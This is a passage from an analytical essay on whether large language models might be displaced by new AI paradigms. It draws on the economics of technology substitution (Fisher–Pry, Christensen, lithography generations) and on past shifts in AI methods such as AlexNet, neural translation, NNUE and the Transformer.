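By late 2026, none of these laboratories had shown a general-purpose system that could rival the leading LLMs. This is only weak evidence that they have failed, because world-model companies disclose little and SSI discloses nothing. Their funding is also small compared with that of the companies they hope to displace. Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter of 2026 than SSI has raised in total.

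These companies aren't betting against compute. SSI chose to scale up as soon as it thought it had something worth scaling. The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026) reports that Odyssey's investors include Amazon and the investment arms of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Sellers of computing power benefit from any method that uses a lot of it, and they would be much less keen to fund one that made their products unnecessary.

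### Sceptics' predictions and the results of 2026

Some of the sceptics' specific predictions have failed badly. In an interview in early 2022, LeCun said that a model trained on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when you push the table, because no text explains it. Within about a year, LLMs could answer such questions. In March 2022, Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and LLMs have improved enormously since.

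LeCun also gave a mathematical reason to expect failure. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each token, the chance that an answer of n tokens contains no mistake is

P = (1 − e)^n

Reasoning models get more accurate as they write more, because RL has taught them to recover from mistakes. If they could never recover, a model that averaged one mistake per thousand tokens would get a 1,000-token answer right 37 percent of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never.

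The hardest test so far came in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The first version of the proof had 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. If each line of the first version had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected mistake, LeCun's formula would give a flawless proof about a 1 in 36 million chance. Claude was able to produce the proof because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow.

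LLMs also did work outside mathematics that many people had thought beyond them. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that translated a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks, and that found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel.

The claim that LLMs can only recombine what people have already written is no longer reasonable if it means they can't solve problems that defeated every human expert. This weakens Byrnes's argument, although the proof isn't a clean test of it because, by Alpöge's account, a human guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. Marcus's argument holds up better, since the proof depended on a symbolic checker.

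The objection about data efficiency still holds, because success in mathematics and programming isn't evidence that models can learn from a few examples. Those fields suit LLMs because a program can check each attempt immediately, and the model can try again as often as the laboratory can afford. Sutskever's complaint about poor generalization also still holds, since the recent acceleration didn't extend to Epoch AI's benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

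Today's models also still can't learn continually, and Genewein's group lists very long tasks and reliable planning as further weaknesses. They also discuss the abstraction barrier, a possible limit proposed by their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Models learn from concepts that people have already formed, and may be unable to form basic new ones from raw observation. A model trained only on writing from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle whether models can form such concepts, because people had already supplied the question, the definitions and the rules of proof.

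### How Google DeepMind treats new paradigms

*From AGI to ASI* covers a later stage of progress, from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system more capable than large organizations of people. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, which could all proceed at once: scaling, new paradigms, large groups of AI agents, and AI that speeds up AI research.

They can make a numerical forecast only for scaling. Each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. They call it "near impossible" to predict true paradigm shifts and their effects, but warn readers not to dismiss new paradigms for being hard to predict. The warning is needed because a forecast made from trend lines leaves out methods that don't exist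 yet.

The report separates evolutions of the current paradigm, such as better memory and continual learning, from shifts, such as a new architecture or training procedure. The distinction is blurry. The report lists explicit world models as a possible shift, but the same section also discusses building world models into agents as part of the current paradigm's evolution. If LeCun turned out to be right, people could easily argue for years over whether world models had replaced LLMs or improved them.

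Genewein's group expects AI progress to need both scaling and, from time to time, new ideas. Every learning method contains assumptions about the world, which speed up learning by ruling out some possibilities. More compute helps until those assumptions limit progress, and then researchers have to change them before more compute can help again. The group thinks shifts to a new paradigm will probably come after attempts to extend the current one have reached their limit.

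The group also doesn't think today's paradigm is bound to reach its limits soon. It draws on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every world a computer could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. No computer can run AIXI, but prediction could in principle accomplish most of what AIXI does, and pretraining a huge model to predict text is a crude approximation of that. Adding planning to such a model might therefore take it well past human ability. The group says these arguments are incomplete and inconclusive.

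If individual models stalled near human level, a laboratory could still run millions of them and organize them into companies or research teams. Genewein's group thinks such collectives might become superhuman through numbers alone. If so, laboratories would have good reason to keep buying chips while they waited for a better method.

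## How new technologies have replaced old ones in other industries

Steelmakers, shipowners and chipmakers have replaced the main technology of their industry, some several times. The change usually took decades, but sometimes only a few years. These cases help show what would make a change from LLMs to another method fast or slow, but we can't use them to predict when it would happen.

### Paradigms and dominant designs

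The economist Giovanni Dosi applied the word "paradigm" to technology in 1982, borrowing it from Thomas Kuhn's account of science. For Dosi, a technological paradigm is a shared view of which problems matter and which scientific principles and materials to use on them. Engineers who share it make steady progress in one direction. In magnetic storage, for example, firms spent thirty years packing more data into each unit of area, according to *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012). Dosi thought engineers working this way tend to overlook other approaches. His paper was theoretical, with examples mainly from the history of semiconductors, and didn't measure how often or how quickly paradigms change.

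In a 1990 study, Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman followed the American cement, glass and minicomputer industries over most of their histories. They identified discontinuities (innovations that sharply improved performance for the price) and dominant designs (designs that made up more than half of new sales or installations for at least four years). After a discontinuity, firms typically tried many rival versions until one became the dominant design, and then progress became gradual. Most technical progress came while these versions were competing, a period that lasted longer when the innovation made existing firms' skills obsolete.

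The version that started the change did not become the dominant design in any of these industries. If AI is similar, the first system to beat LLMs will probably be very different from the one that replaces them, which will take time to find. But three industries are a small sample, and nobody can identify a dominant design until it has won.

### Whether performance follows an S-curve

In a 1986 book, the McKinsey consultant Richard Foster argued that a technology's performance, plotted against the effort put into it, forms an S-curve. Progress is slow while engineers learn the basics, then fast, then slow again as the technology nears its physical limits. A new technology starts lower, on its own S-curve, and takes over when its curve crosses the old one. On this view, flattening progress is a sign that a manager should look for a successor.

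In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested whether technologies improve along a single S-curve, using 14 technologies from four markets, including computer memory, monitors and printers. Performance instead stayed flat for long periods and then rose sharply, often more than once. The curves of rival technologies crossed several times in some cases and never in others.

A larger test by Sood and colleagues supported these findings. It compared nine ways of predicting the performance of 25 technologies in six markets, using 804 years of data in total. A model in which performance improves in irregular steps, with irregular waits between them, made better predictions than smooth curves, including S-curves and the steady exponential growth of Moore's law. Some of the steps probably reflect when companies released products, since laboratories may improve a technology more smoothly than product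 launches suggest.

A flat period is therefore poor evidence that a technology has reached its limit. A manager following Foster's advice could easily abandon a technology just before its next big improvement. People who concluded from GPT-4.5 that LLMs had stopped improving made a similar mistake.

### Christensen's disk drives

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued in 1997 that a new technology can replace an old one while it is still worse. His main evidence was a database of disk drives sold from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s. Around 1980, makers of mainframe computers wanted drives that held 300 to 400 megabytes. New companies were selling 8-inch drives that held 10 to 40 megabytes. These were useless for mainframes but suited minicomputers, whose buyers wanted physically smaller drives. The small drives then improved faster than mainframe makers' needs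 grew, and by the mid-1980s they were good enough for mainframes too. Many established drive makers had listened to their best customers and entered the new market late or not at all.

Christensen called this disruption, which he thought explained failures in many industries. The historian Jill Lepore objected in 2014 that some of the supposed victims of disruption had done well. Seagate was late to sell 3.5-inch drives, but its sales doubled between 1989 and 1990. In 2015, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked industry experts about 77 of the cases Christensen and a co-author had used. Only seven fitted all four main elements of the theory.

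*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) tested the theory of disruption on 36 technologies from seven markets. Technologies that started out worse than the existing one came from established firms as often as from new ones, and they rarely drove established firms out. In lighting, an old technology regained the lead after being overtaken. Old technologies also survive because some buyers use them alongside new ones, according to *How Market Incumbents Can Navigate Disruptive Technology Change* (Journal of Marketing, 2021).

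Christensen's mechanism is real but much less common than he claimed. It is still a good reason not to dismiss a rival to LLMs just because it scores badly on today's benchmarks, since the rival might be better at something they don't measure, such as learning on the job.

### The Fisher–Pry formula

The S-curve works much better as a description of how many users have switched to a new technology. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, fitted the same formula to many such changes. If f is the new technology's share of the market, the ratio of new to old is f/(1 − f), and this ratio grows exponentially:

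f/(1 − f) = e^(c(t − t_h))

Here t is the date, t_h is the date when the new technology reaches half the market, and c sets how fast it replaces the old one. Fisher and Pry defined the takeover time as the time the new technology takes to grow from 10 to 90 percent of the market. Over that period, the ratio of its share to the old technology's share rises from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase, so the takeover time is ln 81, or 4.39, divided by c.

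The basic oxygen furnace, which makes steel by blowing pure oxygen into molten iron, took over from the open-hearth furnace in 10.5 years and reached half the market in 1968. That gives a c of 0.42, which means that the ratio of new to old grew by 52 percent a year. The formula then implies this history:

| Year | Share of the market | Growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1% | 0.4 |
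| 1963 | 10% | 3.8 |
| 1968 | 50% | 10.5 |
| 1973 | 90% | 3.8 |
| 1979 | 99% | 0.4 |

The raw share took eleven years to rise from 1 percent to 50 percent and another eleven to reach 99 percent. It barely moved for several years and then rose quickly, even though c never changed. A slow start followed by a sudden rise therefore doesn't require a late breakthrough.

*Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (Peterka, 1977) includes Fisher and Pry's list of 17 technology replacements. The takeover time was 58 years for synthetic rubber, 42 years for open-hearth steel, which replaced the older Bessemer process, and 20 years for plastic boat hulls. The median for all 17 was 26 years. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) cites many studies that found the same gradual S-shaped pattern in other replacements.

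These studies mostly cover technologies that succeeded, or that seemed certain to. Fisher and Pry's 1971 list also includes plastic replacing metal in cars, which they projected would be half complete by 1981. Cars are still mostly metal by weight. The formula describes a replacement well once it is under way, but it can't be used to predict whether a technology with 1 percent of the market will ever reach 50 percent.

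Peterka tried to explain why the formula works and what determines c. He assumed that once a new technology is established, its growth has to be funded from its own profits. If it is cheaper to produce, its makers earn more per unit and can build more capacity, so its share rises. The speed depends on the difference in production costs, the investment needed for each unit of capacity, and the growth of the whole market. Temporary changes in these tend to average out, which explains the smooth curves. Synthetic rubber departed furthest from the formula, because a huge production effort during the Second World War sped up the change. AI companies also receive a great deal of outside money, so Peterka's assumption fits them badly, and investors could make a successor spread much faster than its own profits would allow.

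### What set the pace in semiconductor lithography

Costs alone can't explain why some better technologies take over at once while others wait for years. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, studied this in lithography, the process that prints circuits on computer chips. A machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. The smallest feature it can print is

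k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ depends mainly on the mask and the resist. Engineers can therefore print smaller features with a new light source, a better lens or better chemistry.

Adner and Kapoor examined all ten contests between an established generation of machines and a new one that went on sale from 1972 to 2009. They interviewed 32 industry experts, read decades of technical literature and obtained detailed sales data. They measured the pace of replacement as the time from the new generation's first sale until its yearly sales overtook the old one's. In every case the new machines could print smaller features from the start, and chipmakers knew about them and wanted better performance.

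All ten were better products, but that was not enough for all of them to win quickly. Three took off almost immediately and three took much longer. Another three, based on electron beams, X-rays and light with a wavelength of 157 nanometers, never took off despite years of work.

Adner and Kapoor explain the differences by two conditions. One is whether the complements, meaning the other things a user needs, are ready for the new technology. For lithography these are masks and resists, and for electric cars they include charging stations. The other is how much the old technology can still improve, whether through its own parts or through its complements. Together the conditions give four predictions:

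| | Old technology has little room to improve | Old technology has much room to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Complements are ready | Fast replacement | Long coexistence, then replacement |
| Complements are missing | Long delay, then fast replacement | Slowest replacement |

The ten cases strongly supported this framework. The fate of the 157-nanometer machines shows how the old technology can win. Machines using light of 193 nanometers had lenses with an NA of up to about 0.93, so with a k₁ of 0.3 they could print features of

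0.3 × 193 / 0.93 ≈ 62 nanometers

Switching to 157-nanometer light with the same lens would have reduced the smallest printable feature to 51 nanometers. But engineers found that putting water between the lens and the wafer let them raise the NA to about 1.35. The old light source could then print 43-nanometer features, and chipmakers could keep much of what they already used with it. Machines using this technique, called immersion lithography, were one of the three generations that took off quickly.

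The study included failures as well as successes, which makes it more useful than a list of famous replacements. Its main weakness is that Adner and Kapoor rated each condition only as high or low, and did so knowing how each contest had ended. Ten cases from one industry also can't show how much each condition matters elsewhere. Their measure starts at the first sale, so it leaves out the time a technology spends in the laboratory, which can be much longer. Researchers began working on extreme ultraviolet lithography in the 1980s, but chipmakers didn't use it for mass production until about 2019.

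### The sailing ship effect

Some writers believe that old technologies improve most when a new one threatens them. An often-repeated claim is that sailing ships improved more in the fifty years after steamships appeared than in the previous three hundred. The supposed reason is that makers work harder once their business is in danger. If this is common, LLMs might improve faster just as a rival technology became a serious threat, which would delay their replacement.

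Old technologies do improve even late in their use. Adner and Kapoor mention sailing ships, the harvesting of pond ice, typesetting machines and carburetors. But improvement after a rival appears doesn't prove that the rival caused it. In 2002 the business scholar John Howells reexamined well-known examples and concluded that rivals rarely had this effect, because the improvements often had other causes. Sandro Mendonça found in 2013 that important improvements to sailing ships came before steam was a serious competitor on ocean routes. Growing trade and competition from other sailing ships also gave shipowners reason to want better ships.

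Daniel Snow studied how carburetors changed when car makers introduced electronic fuel injection. Part of their late improvement may have come from the new technology, without any extra effort to improve carburetors. Carburetors could use electronic parts developed for fuel injection, and their average performance could rise merely because car makers stopped using them in the cars they suited least.

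Sood and colleagues tested whether competition speeds up improvement by inspiring more effort or slows it by dividing money and researchers among more projects. Across their 25 technologies, improvements were smaller and less frequent when more technologies were competing, which is the opposite of what the sailing ship effect would suggest. This is a correlation, and the number of rivals is only a rough measure of how threatened any one technology is. Even so, there is little reason to expect LLMs to improve faster merely because rivals threaten them. LLM developers could instead copy useful parts of a rival method, which seems a more likely way for LLMs to survive.

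### AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps

A technology can take decades to spread even if its performance improves suddenly. The broadest search for sudden improvements is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts. It measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later somebody reached 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years instead of 5, so this is a jump of 95 years.

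AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge lengths to syphilis deaths. It found 88 sudden jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 equal to more than a century. Many of the jumps depended on sparse data or on how the researchers had drawn the earlier trend. Only 14 of the 39 largest were clear departures from past trends, and ten events caused all 14. The study treats the number of events as more meaningful than the number of jumps, because one event can cause jumps in many similar trends.

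Some of the jumps equalled thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per unit of weight by about 7,000 years' worth, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, raised the speed of messages across the ocean by 2,085 years' worth. This measure exaggerates such jumps, however, because even a modest improvement equals centuries of progress when earlier progress was very slow.

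Whether an advance counts as a jump can also depend on the trend line used. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its results don't show how common jumps are in technology generally. It found at least one large, clear jump in 32 percent of its trends and describes this as something like an upper limit. On average, 1.4 percent of new data points were jumps of this kind. Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a jump as large as ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

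Jumps were much more common in single features of a product than in broader measures of its usefulness. Of 16 trends in features such as a ship's size or a building's height, 11 had a jump equal to more than a century of earlier progress. None of the six trends in how well a product did its main job had a jump that large. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per unit of weight than earlier explosives, but at first they weren't clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. Penicillin didn't reduce American syphilis deaths by more than ten years' worth of earlier progress in one jump. There are only a few trends of the broader kind, and AI Impacts chose them all by judgment, so the contrast could be partly accidental. But the contrast is still a good reason to be cautious when a new AI method makes a huge leap on one benchmark.

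### Where replacement was fast

New technologies replaced old ones quickly when users could switch without waiting for anything else to change. Adner and Kapoor cite rotary kilns in cement making and transistors in minicomputers as changes that took quarters rather than years. Builders could use the new cement, and offices could use the new computers, much as they had used the old ones. Electric cars spread more slowly, partly because drivers also needed somewhere to charge them.

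Replacement also takes longer when the old equipment lasts longer. Suppose a market grows by 3 percent a year and owners scrap 4 percent of their old machines each year. Even if every buyer chooses the new kind from the first day, the new machines will take about ten years to become half of those in use. A household finishes a box of soap within weeks, which helps explain why synthetic detergents replaced soap even faster than basic oxygen furnaces replaced open hearths.

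Fast growth can remove this delay even if no one scraps their old machines. If the number of machines triples every year, as the world's stock of AI computing power roughly has, machines bought in the past year make up two-thirds of the total. A successor to LLMs that needed different chips could therefore spread much faster than a new steel furnace did, if manufacturers could make enough of them. A successor that ran on existing chips wouldn't have to wait for new ones to be made.

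According to Peterka, replacement is also faster when the new technology has a large cost advantage and new capacity costs little to build. Many of the slow cases on Fisher and Pry's list were materials such as rubber and paint, where the new product wasn't better for every purpose and its makers had to build factories.

A change of technology looks most sudden from outside when the old technology has little room to improve but the complements for the new one are missing. The old technology keeps a high share for years, then loses it quickly once the complements arrive. Adner and Kapoor expect the market to stop growing during the wait, because buyers have little reason to buy more of the old product. In 2026, LLMs are still improving and their developers' combined revenue more than tripled between January and August, so the LLM market doesn't look like this case.

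## How earlier AI methods were replaced

AI researchers have dropped established methods several times, including four well-documented cases since 2012 in image recognition, machine translation, chess and language modeling. In each case, the field switched within about three years of the new method's first major success, though the idea behind the method was usually much older.

### Image recognition in 2012

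In the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labeled examples. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

The early winners worked in stages that people had designed. One stage described small patches of the picture, for instance by the directions of their edges, and another summarized the patches as a long list of numbers. Only the last stage learned from the labels. AlexNet, the University of Toronto's 2012 entry, was a convolutional network with 60 million parameters that learned every stage from the pixels. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards.

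In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up, according to the organizers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). A version of AlexNet trained on extra images got the more commonly quoted 15.3 percent. Without AlexNet, the best result in 2012 would have been slightly worse than the 2011 winner's 25.8 percent.

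The size of AlexNet's jump in years depends on how one measures error. The winning error fell 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, from 28.2 to 25.8 percent. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points in one year, which would have taken 3.9 years at the earlier rate, so it was about three years ahead. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also gives three years, but four if the trend is measured in the logarithm of the error and six if it is measured in the reciprocal. The longer figures are probably fairer, because removing one point of error gets harder as the error shrinks. But none of these estimates is very reliable, because the trend is based on only two earlier contests.

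The field switched to deep convolutional networks almost at once. In 2013 the contest drew 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used these networks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts the winning error in 2017 at 2.25 percent and a trained person's error at about 5 percent. AlexNet had cut the record error by a little over a third, and within five years its successors had cut it to about a seventh of AlexNet's.

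Yann LeCun and his colleagues began using convolutional networks to read handwritten digits in 1989. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall that the leading vision conference once rejected a paper from LeCun's group on the grounds that neural networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They think earlier networks had disappointed because such networks needed far more labeled data and "hugely more computation". Before their own network won the ImageNet contest, a Swiss team had already won a 2011 contest in recognizing traffic signs with convolutional networks trained on graphics cards.

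### Machine translation from 2014 to 2017

The leading translation systems of 2014 were phrase-based. They split a sentence into short phrases, looked up possible translations in a huge table built from texts that exist in both languages, and searched for the combination and order with the best score. A neural system instead uses a single network, with no table, to read the sentence and write the translation one word at a time.

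Sennrich's timeline in *NMT* begins with a 1987 neural network with a vocabulary of 30 to 40 words. Other groups tried neural translation again in 1997, but they had too little translated text and computing power (*On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation*, 2020). From 2006, researchers used neural networks as parts of phrase-based systems.

A purely neural translation system became competitive in 2014. BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) reported a score of 34.8 for LSTM neural networks on an English–French test, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. The score rose to 36.5 when the networks were used to choose among 1,000 translations from the phrase-based system.

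Their network had to compress the whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers before it began translating. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), which came out the same month, introduced attention to translation. Attention lets the network use all the source words each time it produces a word of the translation, giving more weight to those most relevant to that word.

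In 2015, the only neural entry at WMT, the annual machine translation contest, lost to phrase-based systems. In 2016, human judges significantly preferred neural systems in eight of the nine language directions where one was entered, according to *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017). *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (September 2016) described a neural system that made about 60 percent fewer errors than Google's phrase-based one on several popular language pairs. By 2017, most WMT entries were neural.

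BLEU scores for English–German, which Sennrich (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation*, compiled mostly from the University of Edinburgh's entries, show how fast neural systems overtook the rest:

| Type of system | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Syntax-based (uses grammar) | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 |
| Neural | | | 18.9 | 24.7 |

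The best score rose by 0.85 a year from 2013 to 2015, then by 2.7 in 2016. That is 3.2 years of progress in one year, which put the score about two years ahead of the earlier trend. The neural row alone shows a much bigger change, from clearly worse to clearly better in twelve months, although the 2015 neural entry came from Montreal rather than Edinburgh. BLEU is also a poor way to compare different kinds of system. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) found that systems built on hand-written rules got much lower BLEU scores than human ratings would suggest.

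An experiment a year later helps explain why neural translation had looked bad for so long. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained neural and phrase-based English–Spanish systems on steadily larger samples of the same text. With about 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 and the phrase-based one 16.4. The neural system caught up at around 15 million words, and with all 386 million it led by 31.1 to 28.4. Neural systems also made stranger errors. One trained only on the Koran translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls."

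### Chess after AlphaZero

A chess program searches through possible moves and replies, and uses an evaluation function to judge the positions it reaches. In Stockfish, the strongest open-source program, people originally wrote this function by hand, with terms for factors such as material and king safety, and tuned the weights over millions of test games.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, began with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, so the program could search far more selectively. It looked at about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the practice games, and AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training.

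In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, for a score of 57.45 percent. The Elo scale, which chess players use to measure strength, converts a score s into a difference in rating:

400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)) = 400 × log₁₀(0.5745/0.4255) ≈ 52 points

In an earlier 100-game match, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins and no losses, which implies a lead of 100 Elo points, but critics complained that DeepMind had given Stockfish too little memory and an unnatural time limit. Stockfish was then gaining something like 50 points a year, so AlphaZero's lead was equal to one or two years of ordinary progress. AlphaZero's style of play impressed grandmasters and probably made the jump feel larger than it was.

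DeepMind never released AlphaZero. Volunteers built an open version, Leela Chess Zero, which narrowly beat Stockfish in a leading computer championship in 2019. But Leela needed a good graphics card to play its best, while Stockfish ran on any computer.

The design that took over came from shogi, or Japanese chess. In 2018 Yu Nasu invented NNUE, a small neural network for judging positions. A move changes only one or two pieces, so the program can adjust the network's large first layer instead of recalculating it, and an ordinary processor can then evaluate millions of positions a second. Stockfish's developers added NNUE in August 2020 and kept their old search. They trained the network largely on positions that Stockfish had scored. The change made Stockfish 80 to 100 Elo points stronger, about as much as AlphaZero's lead in the more one-sided of its two matches. Most other leading programs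 soon added similar networks. Stockfish kept using its hand-written evaluation for some positions until the developers removed it in 2023.

Someone who correctly predicted in 2017 that learned evaluation would beat hand-written evaluation could still have bet on the wrong program, because the existing champion incorporated the most useful part of its rival's method and remained the strongest.

### From LSTMs to the Transformer

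An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries what it has learned forward in a memory of fixed size. To train on a passage of 1,000 tokens it has to take 1,000 steps in order, however many chips are available. The Transformer, which eight Google researchers introduced in June 2017, processes the whole passage together. Each layer applies attention within the text:

1. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value.
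2. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, which gives each of them a score.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It combines the values in those proportions and uses the result to update its description of the token.

A graphics card can make the comparisons for all tokens at once because it doesn't have to finish one token before starting the next. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length, reaching about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens.

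The Transformer was built for translation, where it immediately outperformed earlier models. The smaller of its two versions scored 27.3 BLEU on English–German after about 3 × 10^18 FLOP of training. The best earlier score, 26.4, came from an ensemble of convolutional models that had used more than twenty times as much compute.

In language modeling the change took a little longer. ELMo, one of the best-known language models of early 2018, still used LSTMs. That September, a Transformer cut the record perplexity on WikiText-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, from 29.2 to 18.7. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The record had fallen from about 37 to 29 over the previous year or so. At that pace, measured on a logarithmic scale, the new drop would have taken nearly two years. OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, both Transformers, also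 came out in 2018. By the time GPT-3 came out in 2020, almost all new large language models were Transformers.

Most of the Transformer's parts existed before it was introduced. Attention dated from 2014. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make very deep networks trainable, came from image recognition in 2015. By early 2017 several groups had let the words of a text attend to one another. In May 2017 Facebook released a convolutional translator that read all the input words together, translated better than Google's system and ran about ten times as fast. The Transformer overtook it the next month, as *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) recounts. People still argue about whether the Transformer was one sudden step, because its inventors had to drop the step-by-step reading that defines an LSTM, and nobody could have reached it by tuning one.

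Researchers also found scaling laws in LSTMs before they found them in Transformers. In December 2017, more than two years before Kaplan's paper, a team at Baidu showed that the error of LSTM language models falls as a power of the amount of training data. When Kaplan's group later compared the two designs, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as Transformers did, but were worse at predicting later ones.

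The Transformer therefore seems to have been the last of several steps, though the most important one. At first, it improved results by a couple of years' progress at most. Gundlach's group found that its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so it mattered much more once laboratories increased compute enormously.

### How long each change took

In this table, a method reaches general adoption when most of the leading systems use it.

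| Change | Idea | First major win | General adoption | Idea to win | Win to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition: convolutional networks | 1989 | 2012 | 2013 | 23 years | 1 year |
| Translation: neural networks | 1997 | 2016 | 2017 | 19 years | 1 year |
| Chess: neural evaluation | 1995 | 2017 | 2020 | 22 years | 3 years |
| Language modeling: attention | 2014 | 2018 | 2020 | 4 years | 2 years |

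The dates in the second column are the most debatable. The chess date is that of NeuroChess, an early program that learned its evaluation function but played rather badly. Counting from the 1987 network would make the wait in translation 29 years, and counting from the Transformer would make the last wait one year. The dates of adoption are firmer, and all four adoptions were far quicker than the 26-year median on Fisher and Pry's list.

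Researchers could switch quickly because they had little to replace. The contests supplied the data, the winners often published their code, and a team that already owned graphics cards only had to retrain. Chess was slowest because AlphaZero's approach depended on graphics cards, which most players didn't have. In Adner and Kapoor's terms, the card was the missing complement, and the delay ended when NNUE made it unnecessary. But all these dates are for specialists changing their tools, and a whole economy takes much longer to change how it works.

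### Old ideas, hybrids and compute

The three long waits ended when hardware became powerful enough. *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) dates the rise of neural translation to when computers could handle models with millions of parameters, and AlexNet's creators give a similar explanation for progress in computer vision. More data also became available in those years, so compute doesn't explain all of the change. Chess is the clearest example of the effect of compute, because AlphaZero used compute to generate its own training data.

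Each field also went through a period of hybrid systems. The winner of ImageNet's 2013 contest in locating objects used hand-designed features, then a convolutional network to rescore the results. *Neural Machine Translation* (2017), a textbook chapter by Philipp Koehn, describes how neural methods "crept into" one component of phrase-based translation systems after another. In 2016, a phrase-based system with neural scores still tied for first place in Russian–English. As late as 2020, Google Translate used a Transformer to read the source text and an older kind of network to write the translation. Hybrids lasted only a few years in vision and translation, but the chess hybrid is still the standard design.

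The winning methods got more out of the available compute. AlexNet used a simpler activation function that, in a small test, let a network learn six times as fast. The Transformer made fuller use of graphics cards, and NNUE suited the processors people already had. Epoch AI attributes about 45 percent of the progress on ImageNet after AlexNet to more compute, 45 percent to better algorithms and 10 percent to more data. It also finds that over three-quarters of the algorithmic gains came from using compute more effectively.

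### Whether the record supports the bitter lesson

These four cases appear to support Sutton's bitter lesson, since learned features beat designed ones and a neural network beat the phrase table. But Sutton had already used vision and chess as examples, and all four changes, like his examples, are famous because the new method won.

Some methods that used a lot of compute failed, or at least were not widely adopted. Early in 2012 Google trained a network with a billion connections on unlabeled video frames, using 16,000 processor cores for three days, and it became famous for learning to recognize cats. The method was general and could have used more hardware, but within a year the field was following AlexNet, which had been trained on human-labeled images using two graphics cards. Methods built on human knowledge also sometimes beat those that learned from data. WMT's *Findings of the 2016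 Conference on Machine Translation* reports that a system of hand-written rules won English–Russian translation "by a wide margin".

A fair test would list all the methods that researchers were proposing in, say, 2005 and check whether those that gained most from compute did better than the rest. Four success stories can't replace that test. Koehn and Knowles offer better evidence on a narrower question, because they compared the old and new methods on the same text at each dataset size and found that the new one overtook the old as the data grew. But their result doesn't show how to tell in advance whether a method that looks hopeless in small trials will also fail in larger ones, which a researcher choosing between phrase tables and neural networks in 2005 needed to know.

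## How the internet went from slow growth to rapid growth

The internet was about 25 years old before most people had heard of it, and then it seemed to be everywhere within a couple of years. This seemed sudden partly because the internet had been growing steadily from a size too small for outsiders to notice. But traffic also grew many times faster than usual in 1995 and 1996, and then the growth rate fell back almost as abruptly as it had risen.

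### From the ARPANET to a commercial network

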